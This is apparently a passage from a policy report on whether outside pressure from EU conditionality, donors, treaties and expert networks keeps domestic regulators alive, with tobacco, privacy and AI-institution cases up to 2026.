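| Courts and democratic checks | Suspend membership rights, if nearly all governments agree | Serious decline in Hungary and Poland |

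New EU members complied with market law better than some people had predicted. *After conditionality* (Sedelmeier 2008) found that virtually all the new members outperformed virtually all the old ones in their first four years. The pattern mostly held from 2008 to 2015, with Poland as the main exception. Fines can't explain the difference, because old members face the same fines. Sedelmeier suggested that new members are more sensitive to public criticism and that they had invested in the capacity to pass EU laws. Later work gives the second explanation some support, since new members that built better offices for applying EU law before accession complied better afterwards. Studies of how governments apply EU directives have not found a worse record in the new members, though some researchers suspect that these countries apply the laws poorly despite their good figures.

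The EU had also required candidates to build professional, politically neutral civil services, but it could do little to maintain them after accession. Meyer-Sahling (2009), in *Sustainability of Civil Service Reforms in Central and Eastern Europe*, studied all eight countries through legal analysis, over 200 interviews and a survey answered by nearly 3,000 officials. Lithuania, Latvia and, to a lesser extent, Estonia had continued their reforms. Hungary and Slovenia had advanced in some areas and slipped in others. Poland, Slovakia and the Czech Republic had eliminated institutions without replacing them, and in 2006 both Slovakia and Poland abolished their recently created civil service authorities.

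All eight countries had faced the same demand, so the differences probably come from domestic politics, as Meyer-Sahling concludes. Staff training did fairly well, and it was one of the few areas where EU money continued. Officials strongly supported recruitment on merit and political neutrality, though practice lagged behind both the law and their opinions. Their beliefs had lasted better than the institutions, but did not enable them to stop ministers from appointing friends.

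According to *Post-accession compliance with EU gender equality legislation in post-communist new member states*, compliance was much the same after accession as before it. Equality bodies tended to survive where the governing parties liked them. Where the parties did not, survival depended on whether someone with a veto, such as a coalition partner, could block repeal. Researchers usually study vetoes as obstacles to reform, but vetoes also protect a reform once it is in place. They can block new reforms too, so a country that had avoided creating a strong body before accession rarely created one later.

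Governments have the most to lose from democratic rules, because these can threaten their hold on power. Suspending a member's rights requires every other government to agree that it has seriously breached the EU's values, so the threat was not credible in Hungary or Poland. The EU did better when an illiberal measure also broke an ordinary EU law. After it challenged Hungary's decision to lower judges' retirement age, Hungary gave way, but compensated the judges it had forced out instead of reinstating them. Slovakia has since scrapped a prosecution unit that handled corruption cases. EU officials told Swissinfo, in *Slovakia scraps graft prosecution unit despite EU criticism*, that a court case would take months and that any fine would typically be much smaller than the sums the EU can withhold over broader failings.

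For EU candidates, the AI Act belongs with the market rules, because the European Commission can take a member state to court over it. If Albania or Moldova joined, it would have a fairly strong reason to keep its AI regulator. The Commission can't sue Kenya or Peru, so an AI law that either country copied from the EU would have no more outside protection than Poland's civil service authority had.

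### Tobacco programmes that donors paid for

Donors can withdraw more easily than the EU can, and tobacco control has relied unusually heavily on one donor. Michael Bloomberg's foundation, Bloomberg Philanthropies, has committed more than $1.58 billion to reducing tobacco use in poorer countries since 2005, according to the Bloomberg Initiative to Reduce Tobacco Use's *Tobacco Control Grants Program*. The Union, a health organisation that helped manage the grants until 2023, supported work in over 50 countries. *The FCTC Turns 10*, a review of the tobacco treaty's first decade, calls the money critical but says it was never meant to be sustainable and that countries would eventually have to pay for their own programmes.

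Relying on donors is risky. In *Options for Sustainable Funding Mechanisms for FCTC Implementation*, written around 2020 for an alliance of tobacco campaigners, Taylor explains that donor agencies answer to their own parliaments, so they prefer short projects with visible results, and their priorities change when leaders change. Taylor put the worldwide shortfall in tobacco control funding at about $27.4 billion and recommended combining higher domestic tobacco taxes with a pooled international fund.

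Researchers rarely check whether a project's effects last after its funding ends. *Program sustainability post PEPFAR direct service support in the Western Cape* examines HIV services in South Africa after a large American programme withdrew its direct support. It cites estimates that at least 40 to 50 percent of social programmes collapse within a year of losing their funding, and that only about 1 percent of development projects are evaluated after they end. These figures are second-hand, and the article considers the literature they come from weak. If they are even roughly right, most of what donors know about their projects comes from the period when they were still funding them.

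Britain gave £15 million over five years to FCTC 2030, a programme to help poorer countries carry out the tobacco treaty. In *Framework Convention on Tobacco Control 2030*, Siddiqi, Elsey and colleagues (2023) surveyed the responsible official in 14 of the first 15 countries in 2020 and interviewed other people in five countries. Governance received more help than any other area. The treaty expects each government to have a committee or office that coordinates its ministries, but four countries had a working one, and in ten it worked partly or not at all. A medical professional in Nepal said the committee there had not been meeting regularly, even allowing for the pandemic.

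Siddiqi and colleagues also scored the help each country received and the progress it made. Progress was much more closely correlated with technical advice than with money. For smoke-free policies, the correlation was 0.90 for advice and 0.04 for money, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. Advice may work better than money, but governments already drafting a law are also the most likely to ask for legal advice. The researchers had no figures from before the programme, and the officials they surveyed were reporting on their own work. The funding also continued. By 2022 Australia and Norway were paying alongside Britain for help to 17 countries, according to the WHO FCTC Secretariat, so the programme does not yet show whether progress lasts after funding ends.

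Bangladesh tried to rely less on new staff. From 2007 it set up local task forces of existing officials, police and campaigners to enforce its tobacco law, using the mobile courts that already fined people for breaches such as poor food hygiene. *Multi-Stakeholder Taskforces in Bangladesh* (Jackson-Morris, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2015) draws on interviews with 70 people in ten districts where task forces were supposed to be running. Five task forces were working well, and people in those districts reported less smoking in public and less tobacco advertising. The other five rarely met. Using existing officials saves money, but nobody's job depends on the task force. The researchers worked for The Union, which gave them a reason to hope for good results, so their evidence of failure in five districts is perhaps more reliable than their evidence of success in the others.

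The Union and a partner organisation have also tried to measure whether tobacco control programmes are likely to last. *Index of Tobacco Control Sustainability (ITCS)* (Jackson-Morris and Latif, 2016) assessed 24 countries on 31 indicators covering laws, funding, staff and protection from industry interference. A 2024 edition, Vital Strategies' *A Tool To Measure the Sustainability of National Tobacco Control Programs*, covered 31 countries. A similar index would be worth creating for AI because it would cover budgets and staff, which AI surveys mostly leave out. But such an index only measures conditions that experts expect to help a programme last. Testing whether they do would require returning to countries whose grants have ended.

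Domestic funding can be small. India pays for its national tobacco programme from its own budget, but *Impact of India's National Tobacco Control Programme on bidi and cigarette consumption* puts the 2018–19 allocation at less than one US cent per adult, compared with $1.26 per person in high-income countries. A tax reserved for the purpose can work better. Thailand's health promotion foundation has received a 2 percent surcharge on alcohol and tobacco taxes since 2001. The military government that took power in 2014 removed seven of the foundation's board members, but the foundation and its income survived. Kenya's tobacco regulations also require the industry to contribute funding, and a company that challenged them failed to overturn them. AI has no obvious equivalent of a cigarette tax, though a government could charge suppliers for the tests it requires before it buys their systems.

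### The Philippine regulator and its foreign grant

Opponents can also use outside funding to attack the office that receives it. In 2021 a committee of the Philippine House of Representatives questioned the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulated tobacco products, about grants from the Bloomberg programme. Vera Files, a Philippine news organisation, reported that members suggested the money could be "foreign interference" that undermined the country's sovereignty. The congressman who started the hearing represented a tobacco-growing province. FDA officials told the committee that their founding law let them accept outside grants and that Bloomberg had no say over policy, according to ABS-CBN News.

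That July, the Supreme Court confirmed the FDA's authority over tobacco products. Congress then passed a bill that moved regulation of vapes and heated tobacco to the trade department, cut the minimum age for buying them from 21 to 18 and removed a limit on flavours. The health department asked the president to veto the bill, and the FDA supported the request (Villanueva, 2022, *FDA joins DOH in seeking veto of vape bill*). The president neither signed nor vetoed it, so it became law on 25 July 2022 (HealthJustice, *2022 Tobacco Industry Interference Index*).

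Congress might have passed the bill without the grants, because tobacco-growing provinces and vape sellers wanted it for their own reasons. But the grants let opponents argue about sovereignty instead of health. Foreign foundations now pay for AI assessments, which could expose ministries to the same charge. Kenya's AI Bill, for example, would have let the AI commissioner take donations.

### Regulators as their own defenders

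The Philippine FDA lobbied unsuccessfully for its own powers, but European privacy regulators succeeded. The political scientist Abraham Newman argued in 2008 that national data protection authorities were a driving force behind the EU's 1995 privacy directive. Several countries had created such authorities in the 1970s, while others, including Italy, had no privacy law. The European Commission showed little interest in a directive at first, and many companies opposed one.

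National data protection authorities could stop data from leaving their countries. In 1989 the French authority refused to let Fiat's French branch send staff records to Italy until the company signed a contract to protect them. Blocked transfers threatened the single market, a priority for the European Commission, so the Commission proposed common rules. Newman credits the authorities' success to their expertise, their ties to one another and the legal powers their parliaments had given them.

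The directive then protected the authorities by requiring every member state to have an independent one. Hungary ended its data protection commissioner's term early, at the end of 2011. More than two years later, the EU's top court ruled that this broke EU law, but the commissioner did not get the job back.

Outside Europe, Mexico's privacy regulator, INAI, shows that expertise and foreign ties can do little without this kind of protection. INAI also oversaw access to government records, and the constitution guaranteed its independence. From 2021 it chaired the global assembly of privacy regulators. President Andrés Manuel López Obrador called it expensive and useless. In 2023 the Senate left seats on its board empty, so the board could not meet for months, until the Supreme Court let it proceed with fewer members. Congress then amended the constitution, and INAI closed in March 2025, when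 a government ministry took over its work.

Mexico still has a privacy law, but it no longer has INAI, the independent body that supervised data protection. Mexico had joined the Council of Europe's data protection convention in 2018, along with a protocol that requires independent supervision, but this obligation did not save INAI. No foreign court could hear a complaint like the one against Hungary, and Mexico had no EU adequacy decision to lose.

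Brazil's data protection authority, by contrast, has grown stronger. It began as part of the president's office, became formally independent in 2022 and survived the change from a right-wing president to a left-wing one. In September 2025 the new government made it a full regulatory agency with extra duties to protect children online. It had already ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' data to train AI, which showed that it could be useful to a government of either side. INAI was best known for forcing officials to release documents, which can make enemies in any government.

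Like Newman's regulators, AI safety institutes have expertise and a network, but they mostly lack the regulators' legal powers. If a government decides to close one, the institute can't get others' attention by blocking something like the Fiat data transfer.

### What each channel leaves behind

These cases suggest that the channels leave different things in a country, which fail for different reasons.

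| Channel | What it mostly leaves | How it can disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | A legal duty | A government breaks it and nobody can enforce it, as in Mexico |
| Trade or membership condition | A market reason to comply | The reward arrives, recedes or loses value, as in Turkey |
| Assessment or donor programme | A plan, a committee, sometimes an office | Members stop meeting or the grant ends |
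| Expert network or exchange | Trained people | They move abroad, or lack the authority to act on what they know |
| Campaign | Groups that can sue or embarrass a government | Their own funding ends |

Any of the five channels can produce a salaried office, which seems to matter most because somebody has to act on the legal duty and employ the trained people. But an office is easy to close if its only sponsor is foreign. The offices that lasted had income that ministers could not easily cut, or somebody at home or abroad with the power to block their abolition. Offices that were useful to influential people may also have been more likely to survive, though the comparison between Brazil and Mexico is only suggestive.

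Some changes last without an office to maintain them. Firms that have already redesigned a product for the European market may see no reason to change it back, even if their own government loses interest.

### AI institutions after the shocks of 2025 and 2026

Several outside sources of support for AI safety norms have weakened since the start of 2025, though few have disappeared. In July 2025 the United States, which supplied about 8 percent of UNESCO's budget, announced that it would leave the organisation at the end of December 2026. UNESCO survived a larger loss after 2011, when the United States stopped paying dues worth over a fifth of the budget. Its members adopted the Recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, when the United States was not a member.

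The readiness assessments depend mostly on other donors, and they have continued. Kazakhstan began one in May 2026, ten months after the American announcement. The larger danger for partner countries is that UNESCO will have less money for its regular staff, who would follow up the reports. It is too early to tell whether that has happened. It would probably most affect countries such as Cambodia, where the assessment came before any finished strategy.

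The British and American AI safety institutes kept working, but under new names and with a narrower idea of safety. In February 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute and dropped bias and freedom of speech from its focus. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the US government gave it the extra task of guarding against foreign regulation of American technology that the government considers burdensome. Neither government needed to change a law, because neither institute had a statutory mandate.

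The international network dropped the word "safety" from its name as well. Not all partners followed. Australia announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2025, five months after Washington had abandoned the term. Kenya is more exposed to such changes because it joined the network without an institute of its own. Britain's institute no longer works on bias, so a Kenyan official who wants help with a biased lending algorithm has one fewer partner to ask. Help with testing for dangerous capabilities is probably as available as before. No public evidence shows that either renaming led another state to drop a safety rule.

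The EU's main duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying most of them by up to sixteen months, after companies and some governments complained that the technical standards were not ready. Duties on developers of general-purpose models had already begun in August 2025, so the delay affects makers and users of high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, more than it affects frontier safety.

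For a firm in Seoul or São Paulo, the delay weakens the market reason to comply, at least for now. It also helps opponents of a copied law, who can ask why Brazil should hurry when the EU is waiting. Vietnam's National Assembly still passed its AI law three weeks after the Commission's proposal, but the law was nearly finished by then, so its passage is weak evidence of what governments that are still drafting will do. For candidates for EU membership, the deadline they are preparing for has moved, and the formula above depends partly on clear conditions.

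South Korea's AI law is an early test of whether domestic rules survive a change of president. It passed during the crisis that ended in President Yoon Suk Yeol's removal and took effect under his successor. Both main parties had voted for it, so it never faced a hostile government. The new government also decided not to impose fines for at least the first year, so nobody yet knows whether it will use its powers. Peru's AI decree faces a harder test, because Congress removed the president about a month after the government issued it. The decree's new backers would have to find money to enforce it, and a first penalty against a ministry or company would be better evidence that it had lasted than the decree simply remaining in law.
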